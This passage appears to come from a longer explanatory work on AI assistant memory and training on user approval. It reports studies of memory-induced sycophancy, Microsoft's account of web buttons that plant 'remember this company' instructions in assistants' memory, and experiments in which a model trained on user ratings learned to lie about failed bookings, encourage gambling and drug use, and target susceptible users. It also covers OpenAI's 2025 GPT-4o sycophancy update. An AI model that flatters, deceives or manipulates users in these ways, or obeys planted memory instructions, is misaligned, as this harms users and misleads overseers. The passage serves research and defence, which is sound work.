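OpenAI's *Dreaming* (2026) reports that the older system relied on strong cues, such as an instruction to remember a trip, to decide when to save something, but the two studies suggest that much weaker cues were often enough. In June 2026, OpenAI began replacing this system with one that reviews many conversations in the background and does not depend on requests to remember.

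Both studies cover only the older system. Zaman and Hoque report that by September 2026 users no longer saw individual entries by default, and that their exported data no longer seemed to include those entries. If so, outside researchers can't use donated histories to repeat these counts on the new system.

### How closely entries follow what users wrote

Dash and colleagues report that 84% of the content of memories was grounded directly in what users had written. This figure is the average share of an entry's words that also appeared in the user's history, which included earlier memory entries, so a new entry could score high by repeating an old one. The average was 47% when they compared entries only with the message that triggered them, and 63% when they used all the user's messages in the conversation. Shared words are weak evidence of shared meaning, since "User likes Nirvana" and "User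 hates Nirvana" differ by only one word.

In a second test, which looked at meaning, GPT-4o judged that users had stated 77% of the entries somewhere in their history, either directly or in close paraphrase. It rated 14% as logical inferences and 9% as weakly supported or unsupported. In one of the weak cases, a user had asked for bands like Nirvana and ChatGPT had stored that the user likes Nirvana. The 9% may be too high, because some entries may have come from uploaded files that GPT-4o could not see.

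These tests compare an entry with the user's words but do not examine why the user wrote them. Even an accurate record of the traveller's yes in Lisbon could be agent-shaped feedback.

Memory entries can also omit the conditions attached to a remark. Zaman and Hoque warn that ChatGPT turns passing symptoms into lasting traits, for example by storing that someone has a persistent cough. Their counts give this only limited support. Symptoms were the main concern in 16% of the conversations containing health information, but in only 4% of the memory entries containing it. The counts also conflict, since the researchers found health information in 2,899 entries and rated 5,760 as containing none, but there were only 7,051 entries in total. The concern still applies to preferences, since an entry could omit "this time" from a request for "somewhere central this time".

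### How stored notes make agents more agreeable

Retrieved notes can make an agent sycophantic even when the user expresses no opinion in the current conversation. Xiang and colleagues asked models factual questions with and without a note containing the user's mistaken belief. For example, if the question was whether the Great Wall is visible from space, the note might say that the user had learned at school that it is. Accuracy fell in all three models tested. It dropped most in DeepSeek-V4-Flash, from 56.1% to 40.2%, and that model's rate of sycophantic answers rose from 24.3% to 52.3%.

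Pulipaka and colleagues tested 18 models on 200 cases in which stored beliefs might distort an answer. The median failure rate was 97.8%, and GPT-5.2 had the lowest, at 59%. These figures do not estimate how often assistants fail in everyday use, because the researchers used a search procedure to find cases that made models fail and counted a case as a failure if any one of three answers was bad. Under that rule, a model that gives a bad answer a quarter of the time would fail 58% of cases (1 − 0.75³). But failures fell substantially when the researchers removed the stored beliefs, so those beliefs caused many of the failures.

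For *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2025), 38 students at American colleges asked a chatbot their everyday questions for two weeks, and the researchers condensed each student's conversations into a memory profile. They then asked five models for advice on ten personal disputes, adapted from Reddit posts whose readers had judged the poster to be in the wrong. A reply counted as sycophantic if it did not suggest that the poster had done anything wrong.

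| Model | Sycophantic replies without a profile | Change with a memory profile |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +45 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +33 points |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 73% | +16 points |
| GPT-5.1 | 41% | No significant change |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | No significant change |

For the first three models, the full conversations increased sycophancy by only 2 to 12 points, although they contained more information about the student. The profiles came with an instruction to personalise the answer, and Jain and colleagues suggest that this instruction may matter more than the information. If so, developers could reduce the effect by rewording the instruction. The result for GPT-5.1 shows that a model can use a profile without becoming more agreeable. Commercial assistants may behave differently, because the researchers wrote both the profiles and the instruction, and newer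 models have since replaced the ones they tested.

Memory-induced sycophancy can strengthen the preference loop. Suppose the traveller asks which part of Vienna would suit her, without hinting at an answer. An assistant with the note "prefers central hotels" may reply with reasons to stay in the centre. In Batista and Griffiths's experiment, people became more confident when they saw examples chosen to fit their guesses, but they had to state a guess first. An assistant with memory can instead use a preference recorded from an earlier trip.

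### Buttons that write to memory

Outsiders can write to memory too. In February 2026, Microsoft researchers described how companies had tried to do this with buttons that offered to summarise a web page with AI. Each button linked to the visitor's own assistant, with a request already filled in. Besides the request for a summary, the text included an instruction to remember the company, for instance as a trusted source for future conversations. A visitor who read only the summary might not notice that instruction.

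The technique relies on the request seeming to come from the user. The studies of donated histories would probably have counted such an entry among the few that users requested, because the message contained the word "remember". It would also have scored well for grounding, since the user's message directly stated its content. Neither measure can distinguish a planted entry from one the user wanted.

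Over 60 days, Microsoft examined links to AI assistants in email traffic and found about 50 distinct prompts of this kind from 31 companies in 14 industries, including finance, health and legal services. The companies were real businesses, and one sold security products. Some prompts tried to insert complete marketing copy into the assistant's memory. Microsoft traced the practice to free tools that generate such buttons and advertise them as a way to get AI to cite a website more often. Microsoft also describes other routes, such as hiding instructions in documents or persuading people to paste them in.

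These figures count attempts. Microsoft does not report how many people clicked, how often an assistant stored the instruction, or whether any entry changed a recommendation or a purchase. It demonstrated the method with a fictional website, which then appeared in the assistant's memory as a trusted source. Its example of a finance chief who signs a contract worth millions on a poisoned assistant's advice is also invented. Microsoft says success varied between assistants and over time, and that in several cases it could no longer reproduce behaviour reported earlier. Microsoft sells an AI assistant and security software, so it has an interest in publicising the threat and presenting its own defences as effective.

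Website owners have long tried to influence search results, but a search page shows competing results side by side, so competitors can look at it and complain. The entry that one of these buttons adds to an assistant's memory affects only that user's assistant, and nobody else is likely to see it.

### How a planted entry produces a genuine one

A planted entry is valuable to a company largely because the user trusts the assistant. The traveller would probably be sceptical if a hotel chain told her it was the best choice in Vienna. If her assistant recommends the chain because of a planted note, the claim comes from a source that has a record of her past trips and no apparent reason to favour the chain. Unlike a sponsor who controls the assistant's instructions, the chain needs no agreement with the operator, so the operator may not know about the promotion either.

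If she takes the advice and books a room, the assistant may store a second note that she likes the chain's hotels. This note is based on her own booking, and she would confirm it when asked if she enjoyed the stay. If she later finds and deletes the planted entry, the second note remains and can lead to the same recommendation.

*MemoryDojo* (2026) provides a way to measure this spread. It sorts later sessions in which the assistant retrieves planted content by whether that content came from the original entries, from other entries it had spread to, or from both. Suppose there are ten such sessions, four with only the original entry, three with only a copy and three with both. If the original were deleted, the assistant would still retrieve planted content in six of the ten.

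A long history of genuine entries only partly protects a memory against planted ones. *MemPoison* (2026) tested two memory systems containing up to 500 records and found that corruption declined as the number of records grew but remained substantial.

### Filtering what the model reads

Pulipaka and colleagues compared two kinds of filter for keeping some notes out of the prompt. One admitted only notes similar enough in meaning to the request, and the other had a second model choose the relevant notes. The table gives average failure rates. Leakage means that notes on one subject distorted an answer on another.

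| Filter | Leakage | Sycophancy | Failure to use helpful notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 88% | About 20% |
| Strict similarity threshold | 0% | 14% | 97% |
| Selection by a second model | 31% | Nearly unchanged | 27% |

The strict threshold reduced sycophancy mainly by turning memory off. The second model kept most of the helpful notes but barely reduced sycophancy, perhaps because a user's beliefs about a subject are usually relevant to questions about it. Pulipaka and colleagues also tried changing the instructions for using notes. Telling models to ignore notes unless strictly necessary again made them ignore useful ones too. The best compromise was to tell models to sort notes by relevance and never treat the user's beliefs as facts.

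Relevance filters offer little protection against memory poisoning. A planted note recommending a hotel chain is relevant to a request for a hotel, and so is a mistaken note about what the traveller prefers. An assistant can also block suspicious instructions before storing them. Microsoft says its assistant filters out known attack patterns and separates the user's instructions from outside content, but it gives no success rates for either measure.

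### Labels, user review and expiry

A source label tells the user where a note came from. When ChatGPT's memory launched in 2024, it did not link entries to particular conversations, and deleting a chat did not delete the memories saved from it (OpenAI's *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT*). A later feature shows which information ChatGPT used to personalise an answer and lets the user edit or delete it (Engadget's *ChatGPT's memory is getting better, especially if you're on the free tier*). This can help the user trace a strange recommendation to the note behind it.

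She also needs to know how the note got there in order to judge it. A useful label would distinguish a preference she volunteered from a suggestion she accepted, a conclusion the system drew, or text from a website. The tool that Monteiro and colleagues built does part of this by linking every inference to the messages it came from. But if the note came from a summary button, that link would lead to a message that appears to be her own, so the label would also have to show that a website had filled in the request.

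Users can also review what the assistant has stored. Microsoft advises them to delete entries they don't remember creating and to ask the assistant to explain suspicious recommendations. ChatGPT now has a summary page where users can correct entries or ask ChatGPT not to mention them again, as The Decoder's *ChatGPT now saves narrative dossiers about you* reports. But the summary may omit some memories, according to a reply to chiemi_baba in the OpenAI user forum thread *How Does ChatGPT Decide Which Memories to Retrieve?* When Zaman and Hoque tried the older system themselves, it did not always notify them when it saved something.

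A user who read a complete list of memory entries could still miss some problems. In Wu's experiment, participants did not object to 91% of false reports about choices they had made minutes earlier. The traveller might notice a company she has never heard of among her trusted sources, but the entry "prefers central hotels" would look familiar after two trips to city centres.

Expiry removes or revises old notes without relying on the user to find them. ChatGPT's new system can change "going to Singapore in July" to "went to Singapore in July 2026" once the trip is over. In OpenAI's own tests, long-term accuracy rose from 52.2% in 2025 to 75.1% in 2026, according to Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization*. Expiry is easier for facts with dates than for preferences or trusted sources, which have no date to show when a note is outdated.

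A developer could instead delete any preference that the user has not confirmed within, say, six months. This would suit influence that fades. Most of the effect of AI persuasion on political opinions, for example, faded within five to ten months. But if every booking counts as confirmation, the note "prefers central hotels" may never expire. Only a choice made without the note's influence, such as one from a list that includes the hotels by the river, should count.

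## Training on user approval: simulated users, GPT-4o and Claude conversations

Training on user approval changes the language model itself, unlike saving a note in an assistant's memory. If an assistant talks a traveller into choosing a central hotel, she gives it a thumbs-up, and the developer trains on that rating, the next version will be slightly more likely to persuade other people in the same way.

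Developers have mostly paid annotators to judge responses. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) explain why ordinary users' feedback is increasingly attractive. It is free, it suits a company that wants satisfied customers, and it could help a model adapt to each person. That adaptation also brings a risk. A model usually knows nothing about the annotator who will judge its answer, so it can only learn tricks that work on annotators in general. It may know a great deal about a user, so it could learn tricks that work on that particular person.

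Errors that come from influence push training in a particular direction, unlike Wu's random label flips. For example, a model trained on user approval learns to flatter users if flattery reliably earns approval.

### A training loop with simulated users

Williams and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, on the approval of simulated users in four settings. The model had already had safety training.

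| Setting | Situation | What users rewarded | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy | A user wants to continue a harmful habit, such as gambling | Support for the habit | To encourage it |
| Booking | A user wants a flight, room, table or ticket, but the booking tool fails | Hearing nothing about the error | To claim success or discourage the booking |
| Advice | A user is unsure about trying something harmful, such as smoking | A good experience after trying it | To leave out the risks |
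| Politics | A user's question reveals an opinion | Agreement | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote about 128,000 opening situations, and each conversation lasted one or two turns. Another language model played the user and rated every reply from 1 to 10. Williams and colleagues used the probability it gave to each rating to calculate an average:

reward = Σ (rating × probability of that rating)

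A reply that would get an 8 with probability 0.75 and a 4 with probability 0.25 scores 7. The researchers used the top sixteenth of conversations in place of those with a thumbs-up and the bottom sixteenth in place of those with a thumbs-down. Out of 160 conversations, they kept ten of each and discarded the other 140.

They then trained the model with Kahneman–Tversky Optimization, which makes replies like the approved ones more likely and replies like the disapproved ones less likely. The method doesn't need two answers to the same request, so it suits thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which users generally give to one answer at a time. They ran new conversations with the updated model and repeated the cycle until ratings stopped rising.

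The model learned to manipulate users without being told to. Its replies varied at random, and slightly more indulgent ones tended to score slightly higher and so influence the next round of training. Williams and colleagues had expected safety training to make harmful behaviour difficult to learn, but it appeared within a few rounds and grew more extreme.

### What the model did for a good rating

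In one therapy conversation, a pharmacist with a gambling habit said she was thinking of taking medication from work and selling it to buy lottery tickets. The trained model called the plan clever and told her how to avoid being noticed.

In the booking conversations, users could not see that the tool had failed. Sometimes the model claimed to have made the booking. At other times it ignored the failure and asked for more details, or questioned whether the trip was a good idea, for instance because of the weather. Questioning the trip could corrupt a preference record. If a traveller drops her trip to Lisbon after her assistant raises doubts about the weather, the assistant may store that she decided against Lisbon, even though it raised those doubts because its booking tool had failed.

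The advice setting comes closest to a full preference loop. The model's advice affected whether the simulated user tried the activity. The user then had a good experience, which raised the later ratings used in training. In the other settings, the model mostly learned what users already rewarded. Williams and colleagues therefore call the behaviour "feedback gaming". They reserve the older term "feedback tampering" for deeper and more lasting influence, such as changing someone's values.

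Problematic behaviour also increased significantly in three of Google's Gemma 2 models, the largest with 27 billion parameters, so the results were not limited to Llama.

### When 2% of users are susceptible

At first, every simulated user rewarded bad behaviour. Williams and colleagues accept that this is unrealistic for therapy, where many people value hard truths, so they created a second kind of user who rewarded honest advice. Each conversation began with notes about the user, much like an assistant's memory. The notes described the users who rewarded bad behaviour as gullible or dependent on the chatbot, and the others as independent.

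Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the model learned to encourage harmful habits in that group and to advise everyone else properly. A calculation with invented ratings shows why. Suppose encouragement earns 9 from susceptible users and 2 from the rest, while honest advice earns 5 and 8. The average ratings are then

honest with everyone = 0.02 × 5 + 0.98 × 8 = 7.94

encouraging to everyone = 0.02 × 9 + 0.98 × 2 = 2.14

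encouraging only to the susceptible = 0.02 × 9 + 0.98 × 8 = 8.02

Training for approval favours the last policy, even though it scores only 0.08 points higher than honesty. A company that monitored average satisfaction would hardly notice the difference. Keeping only the highest- and lowest-rated conversations can also give a small group of users influence beyond their share of the population. If a developer pooled all the conversations and the susceptible 2% of users gave the highest ratings, those users would supply nearly a third of the top-rated sixteenth.

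A restaurant owner, exhausted and three days off methamphetamine, asked a model trained with 10% susceptible users whether to take a small dose to get through the week. The model told him to take it when the notes about him described him as overly dependent on the chatbot, but encouraged him to stay off the drug when they described him as open to other ways of managing stress. His message and the rest of the notes were the same in both cases.

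The model also learned to target susceptible users when nothing described them as gullible. In further tests, half the users were susceptible. In one test, the notes differed only in saying that susceptible users liked red and the others liked blue. The model learned to target the susceptible users even faster than before, perhaps because the word "gullible" had prompted some caution. In another test, both kinds of user opened with the same message and differed only in how they reacted. The model behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with susceptible users and 20% of those with the others.

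### Countermeasures that failed or moved the problem

Williams and colleagues first tried mixing ordinary safety examples into the training, but even when these made up as much as 75% of the data, they did little to reduce harmful behaviour in therapy conversations. The examples did improve the model's results on public tests for sycophancy and toxic language, which made it look safer than it was. Even the most harmful models often scored about the same as the original on these tests, and the model trained with 2% susceptible users showed no difference from it. A general test is unlikely to contain the cues that set off the behaviour.

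The second countermeasure used GPT-4o-mini to filter out harmful conversations before the model could learn from them as good examples. The researchers tried several versions of the filter, including one with a written set of principles and one that used the rejected conversations as bad examples. Filtering often helped, but no version was clearly best.

In the booking setting, the filter stopped the model from learning to lie about successful bookings, but the model instead learned to discourage users from booking. The filter's instructions explained that users could not see errors and that hiding an error was deceptive. A false claim about a booking is easy to identify, but a question about the weather that discourages a user from booking could be sincere. In the therapy and politics settings, the filter caught most of the clear cases, but the model became harmful by learning from borderline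 conversations that the filter let through.

Reading the model's reasoning was not a reliable safeguard either. When Williams and colleagues asked for private reasoning before each reply, that reasoning almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user, and it often included plans to mislead them. The model's training had not included written reasoning, and the researchers caution that such text may not reflect how a model reaches its answer.

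### What simulated users can and cannot show

The simulations show that a simple training method can turn a safety-trained model into a manipulative one if some users reward manipulation. They can't show how many real users would reward it, because the researchers decided what the simulated users rewarded. They made the booking tool always fail and harmful actions lead to good experiences. Every simulated conversation also received a rating, whereas real users choose which conversations to rate.

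The simulations provide little evidence about lasting influence on what people want. Williams and colleagues tried training over as many as ten steps, but it became unstable and did not noticeably increase harm. They argue that their results matter as long as a small minority of real users give feedback of this kind. The 2% experiment supports this argument, but real users in that minority would also have to give feedback often enough, and reveal enough about themselves, for a model to learn to distinguish them from other users. Running the full experiment on people would be expensive, and hard to justify because the conversations involve drugs and violence.

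*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) provides some evidence from human evaluators, who had limited time to judge models' answers to reading questions and programming tasks. After training on human feedback, the models became better at convincing the evaluators but no better at the tasks, and the evaluators accepted more wrong answers. The researchers could measure the gap between approval and correctness because these tasks have right answers, whereas a developer may have only users' approval to go by when a model recommends hotels.

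### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI encountered a milder version of the problem in ChatGPT, which 500 million people used each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. On 24 and 25 April 2025, the company released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the model's instructions on Sunday 27 April in response. The next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

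OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once. They cover matters such as whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. The April update added a signal built from thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. In a simplified version with only two signals, the model would learn to maximise

total reward = (1 − w) × main signal + w × user approval

where w is the weight on approval. Suppose an honest reply scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.4 on approval, and a flattering one scores 0.5 and 0.9. With w at 0.1, the honest reply wins by 0.76 to 0.54. With w at 0.4, the flattering reply wins by 0.66 to 0.64, although the main signal still ranks it well below the honest one. These numbers are invented, and OpenAI does not give its own.

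OpenAI's explanation is tentative. The update combined changes to the use of feedback and memory with fresher data, among other changes, and each had looked beneficial alone. OpenAI's early assessment was that each may have contributed once they were combined, and it believed that together they had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. User feedback sometimes favours agreeable answers, so OpenAI thought it had likely amplified the shift. OpenAI had also seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence that it did so broadly. Neither of its two posts describes a test that removed only the thumbs signal, so how much that signal contributed is unknown.

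Before release, the company's standard evaluations of the update looked good, but none of those used to approve a release measured sycophancy. The company also ran A/B tests, which give a new version to a small share of users and compare their reactions with everyone else's. The users who tried the update seemed to like it. But A/B tests count clicks on thumbs-up and thumbs-down, among other things, so they partly measured the kind of feedback the model had just been trained to improve. Similarly, a recommender system looks accurate when its predictions influence the ratings used to check them.

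Some expert testers had said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because of positive signals from users, and later called that the wrong decision. It promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to let behaviour problems block a launch even when the metrics looked good. It also planned an optional early testing phase and said it would give much more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. OpenAI did not promise in either post to stop using thumbs-up and thumbs-down data.

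### Three kinds of distortion in Claude conversations

Anthropic has since measured how users rate conversations in which an assistant may have had too much influence. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. One Claude model filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and another graded the rest for three kinds of distortion, from "none" to "severe".

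Suppose a woman asks whether her partner is being manipulative. If the assistant says yes based only on her account, it may distort her view of reality. If it tells her to prioritize protecting herself over repairing the relationship, it may replace her values with its own. If it writes an angry message and she sends it unchanged, she may do something that doesn't reflect what she cares about. The table gives approximate rates from Anthropic's summary of the study.

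| Kind of distortion | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reality | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgement | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Action | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

These are the rates of conversations with features that could lead to distortion. The researchers rarely knew what a user valued or did next. They found signs that a user had actually adopted a false belief in 0.048% of conversations, and signs that a user had acted against their own values in 0.018%. Both figures are probably too low, since people who regret following advice may never return to say so.

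Conversations with severe potential for distorting reality are rare, but an assistant with 100 million conversations a day would still have about 76,000 of them daily. Moderate or severe potential appeared in about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1% of those on software development, which accounted for about 40% of use.

More than 95% of the classifier's ratings fell within one level of a human's, but the scale has only four levels, so a "moderate" rating would count as agreeing with a "severe" one. Sharma and colleagues say the results give a broad picture rather than precise estimates.

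### Higher approval for flagged conversations

Claude users can rate a conversation with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Sharma and colleagues classified more than 500,000 rated interactions from late 2024 to late 2025 and calculated the positivity rate for each group:

positivity rate = thumbs-up / (thumbs-up + thumbs-down)

Conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three kinds of distortion had a higher positivity rate than the overall baseline. A developer who rewarded thumbs-up clicks would therefore reward these conversations more often than average. Sharma and colleagues present the result as a warning about what could happen if a company trained on the clicks, but the study does not show that Anthropic does so.

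In conversations with signs that distortion had actually occurred, approval fell well below the baseline when value judgements or actions were distorted. The drop is partly a result of how distortion was measured, because one of the signs was an expression of regret, such as a user saying that a message she had sent "wasn't me". When beliefs were distorted, approval stayed above the baseline, even though some users had acted on their false beliefs.

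The comparison doesn't establish that distortion made people click thumbs-up. Each click applied to a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same user would have rated a more careful answer. People who choose to leave ratings may also differ from those who don't. Subject matter may explain part of the difference, since programmers may be quick to mark down code that fails, but it can't explain all of it, because Sharma and colleagues found consistent patterns within every subject area.

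Flagged conversations also became more common among the rated ones during the year, particularly after May 2025. The timing roughly matches the release of new Claude models, but the rise was gradual. Users may also have become more willing to discuss personal problems. As models improved, fewer people may have left ratings to complain about simple failures, which would increase the share of other kinds of conversation. The data can't separate these explanations or connect the rise to training on approval.

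### Whether a reward model favours the same answers

Sharma and colleagues tested whether a reward model corrects for users' tastes or passes them on. Anthropic had trained the model to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. The researchers wrote 360 conversations that would encourage an assistant to take over a user's judgement, and generated 32 replies to each. They then used the reward model to choose among the replies by best-of-N selection, as in Wu's test.

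Picking from more replies did not much change the share that took over the user's judgement. For comparison, the researchers simulated one selector that always avoided such replies and another that always chose them. The real reward model resembled neither. It did not show the leaning found in the raw user ratings, but it provided little protection against it.

In one example, a user who hadn't eaten by one o'clock and had a report due asked the assistant to "just decide for me". One reply ordered the user to stop and eat. Another gave much the same advice but added that the user knew their own situation best. The reward model scored the first reply 0.838 and the second −0.139. If the scores follow the Bradley–Terry rule, that gap means a rater would choose the first reply about 73% of the time.

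The researchers selected this example because the reward model had preferred the more commanding reply, so it isn't typical. It also shows that the label can be debatable, since many people in that position would want to be told to eat lunch and would find the extra sentence a nuisance. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that their grader, another Claude model, sometimes graded replies with identical advice differently because one included a phrase like "you know best".

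### What flattery does to the rater

To learn whether agreement itself raises approval, researchers have to control which users the AI agrees with. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports controlled experiments in which some participants received sycophantic answers and others did not. The experiments dealt with conflicts between people, including real ones from participants' own lives.

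People who received the sycophantic answers became more convinced they were in the right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated the answers higher, trusted the AI more and were more willing to use it again. The groups differed only in how the AI answered, so its agreement caused the higher ratings.

These ratings are agent-shaped feedback in a strict sense, because the same answer changed what participants thought of their conflict and raised the score they gave it. A developer who collected the scores would have evidence that sycophantic answers are better, and the trust those answers had created would give the next answer more influence. Cheng and colleagues did not train a model on the ratings. Williams and colleagues trained on ratings from simulated users, and OpenAI used clicks from real users but did not isolate their effect. No study here follows real people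 through the whole loop, in which an agent influences them, they approve of its answers, and a model retrained on that approval influences them again.

### When approval is a good guide

User approval is still often informative. OpenAI says that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, and user feedback was among the signals it was watching when it recognised the April problem within days. Most conversations with Claude are on subjects where distortion is rare, and a programmer who approves of working code gives the developer useful information. Paid annotators and standard tests have faults too, and OpenAI's tests missed what users and experts noticed. A developer who ignored approval altogether would lose an inexpensive way to learn that an assistant is rude, slow or wrong.

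People may also defer knowingly. Sharma and colleagues say the higher ratings could reflect a robust human desire to do so, and they don't treat deference as harmful in itself. Patients follow doctors' advice, and adults sometimes choose to let someone else take charge. Anthropic points out that users in flagged conversations were rarely passive; they asked what to do, requested complete messages and usually accepted them without objection. A tired traveller who tells her assistant to pick any decent hotel has made her own decision, and an assistant that responds by asking about her values has misunderstood her.

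Her thumbs-up could mean that she was glad to have the choice made for her, that she liked the hotel, or that the assistant had convinced her she liked it. Only the first two reflect preferences she brought to the conversation or formed by staying at the hotel.

Asking users for approval later, as OpenAI planned, would help with some of these cases. A traveller who praises her assistant for a booking it never made will lower her rating when she reaches the hotel, and people who regret sending a message the assistant wrote may lower theirs within days. Later ratings would help much less with false beliefs, because the Claude users who adopted them remained satisfied. A persuasive assistant could score well on long-term satisfaction for years, because it may have influenced the users who rate it.

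## Which preferences an agent should serve when it can change them

A persuasive assistant can distort the ratings its developer uses to judge it, and over time it may also change what its users like. Better record-keeping would solve only the first problem, because an agent can accurately record a taste that it created. A small numerical model helps separate the two problems. Its values are invented, so it illustrates how the feedback loop works but not how strong it is in practice.

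### The loop in numbers

Suppose that the traveller, left to herself, would rate central hotels at u = 40 on a scale from 0 to 100. The agent first suggests a rating a, and she then states

r = (1 − w)u + wa

where w is the weight she gives to the suggestion. The more she trusts the agent, the higher w is likely to be. Here it is 0.6, twice the average weight that people give to advice in judge–adviser experiments. If the agent suggests 80, she states 0.4 × 40 + 0.6 × 80 = 64, which is 24 points above her own view.

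The outcome over many rounds depends on what the agent suggests next and whether the user's taste changes. In the last two rows of this table, her taste moves a tenth of the way towards each rating she states.

| What the agent does after the first round | Its record | Her own taste |
|---|---|---|
| Stores 64 and stops asking | Stays at 64 | Stays at 40 |
| Suggests its last record each time | Falls to 40 | Stays at 40 |
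| Suggests its last record plus 5, for a sponsor | Settles at 47.5 | Stays at 40 |
| Suggests its last record, and her taste moves | Settles at 45.2 | Settles at 45.2 |
| Suggests its last record plus 5, and her taste moves | Ends up rising by about 0.65 a round | Ends up rising by about 0.65 a round |

If the agent stops asking, its record stays wrong by 24 points. If it keeps asking and suggests its last record each time, the error shrinks to 14.4, then 8.6, then 5.2, and is below 1 by the seventh repeat. The error shrinks because her own view makes up 40% of each answer, which moves the record closer to that view every round. So the loop can correct itself, provided that the agent keeps asking and she can still say no to the centre.

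A small but constant push prevents this. With a sponsor adding b points to every suggestion, the record settles at

record = u + b × w / (1 − w)

With w at 0.6, the sponsor's 5-point push causes an error of 7.5 points. The error would be about 2 points with w at 0.3 and 45 points with w at 0.9, so her trust in the agent matters more than the size of the push.

In the last two rows, she gradually comes to like what she has said she likes. Without a sponsor, the single suggestion of 80 permanently raises her taste by about 5 points, and the record ends up correct. With a sponsor, her taste never settles. After 50 rounds it is about 76, and the record is only about 6 points above it. Someone who checked the record against her current taste would find it fairly accurate and miss that her taste had moved 36 points.

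The endless rise is a worst case because nothing in the model pulls her back towards 40. In the follow-up by Hackenburg and colleagues, most of the change in people's political opinions had faded within five to ten months.

The agent cannot work out u from r alone. If someone rates the centre at 64 after a suggestion of 80, they could have a taste of 40 and give the suggestion a weight of 0.6, have a taste of 60 and give it a weight of 0.2, or have a taste of 64 and ignore it. Collecting more ratings may not help. Once the sponsored record has settled, the agent suggests 52.5 and she states 47.5 in every round, so each new rating gives the same equation with the same two unknowns.

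The agent can resolve this by asking her for one rating without making a suggestion. If she states 40, then u is 40, and comparing this with her earlier answer gives w = (64 − 40) / (80 − 40) = 0.6. Real ratings vary from day to day, so the agent would need several. It would also need to collect them early, because after 50 sponsored rounds an unprompted rating would be about 76. The agent could learn her current taste from that rating, but not the 40 she started with.

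Even if the agent knew both numbers, it would need a rule for deciding whether to book her a hotel that suits a taste of 40 or one that suits a taste of 76.

### Decision problems in which the reward changes

Carroll and colleagues examined what such a rule could be. Researchers usually describe an agent's task as a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of situations, a set of actions, the chances that each action leads from one situation to another, and a reward for each step. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing actions, and the best policy has the highest expected total reward.

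In this standard version, the reward function (the rule that scores each step) never changes. Carroll and colleagues let it depend on the person's "cognitive state", which includes preferences, beliefs, emotions and anything else that affects how they judge what happens. The agent's actions can change that state, so the same action may earn a different score later. They call this a dynamic reward Markov decision process.

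In Carroll and colleagues' main example, an AI system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob initially doesn't want to see any, and scores the first one at −100. Seeing it turns him into a conspiracy theorist who scores each further one at +100 and wants the system to keep showing them. If it stops, he returns to his original state. Each version of Bob would want his own choice to apply even if he became the other version, so no policy is best for both. They call such a problem normatively ambiguous.

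The best choice depends on whose scores count. Suppose doing nothing is worth 0 to the original Bob, and the system shows him conspiracy theories for five steps. If Bob scores each step as he experiences it, the total is −100 + 4 × 100 = 300. If he scores all five steps at the end, it is 500, and if the original Bob scores them all, it is −500. The first two totals favour turning Bob into a conspiracy theorist, while the third favours leaving him alone.

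Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives.

| Objective | Whose judgement counts | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person at each step | Rewards moving people into states in which they give higher scores |
| Final reward | The person at the end | Ignores every earlier objection |
| Initial reward | The person at the start | Can lock in old preferences |
| Natural shifts reward | The person as they would have become without the agent | Gives up on helping them do better than that |
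| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each step, while the agent must leave the course of their preferences unchanged | May permit little beyond doing nothing |
| Myopic reward | The person now, for the next step only | Still rewards influence that pays off at once |
| Privileged reward | One version of the person, chosen as correct | Somebody has to choose it |
| ParetoUD | Every version the person could become | A single version can block an action |

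Several existing methods resemble objectives near the top of the table. Recommender systems that learn from clicks roughly maximise real-time reward. Training on human comparisons, in which raters judge a response after reading it, can resemble maximising final reward. A response that flatters the rater or hides its own faults may then score well because of its effect on the rater.

Scoring an agent by the user's initial preferences gives it nothing to gain from changing them, but people also change for good reasons. Carroll and colleagues imagine a therapy chatbot that learns what Charlie wants while he still endorses unhealthy patterns of thought. It would go on encouraging those patterns, although he might have come to question them. Similarly, if Bob was already a conspiracy theorist when the system learned his preferences, it would keep him one. Asking him again later might not help,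 because he would ask for more of the same.

Optimising for initial reward can even lead an agent to change a person. In an example that Carroll and colleagues adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it would not make him happy. Once he becomes one, he dislikes it. An agent that served Derek's original preferences would motivate him to write, then keep him writing against the new wishes it had helped to create.

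ParetoUD requires a policy to be unambiguously desirable (UD), which means that every version of the person must consider it at least as good as no action at all. Among these policies, the agent picks one that it could not improve for one version without making it worse for another. This allows some influence. If every version of the traveller would benefit from knowing that the trams run all night, the assistant can tell her, even if the fact changes what she wants. In Bob's case, the only unambiguously desirable policy is to do nothing. Where the versions disagree this much, Carroll and colleagues suggest asking whether anyone should build the system.

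### How far ahead the agent plans

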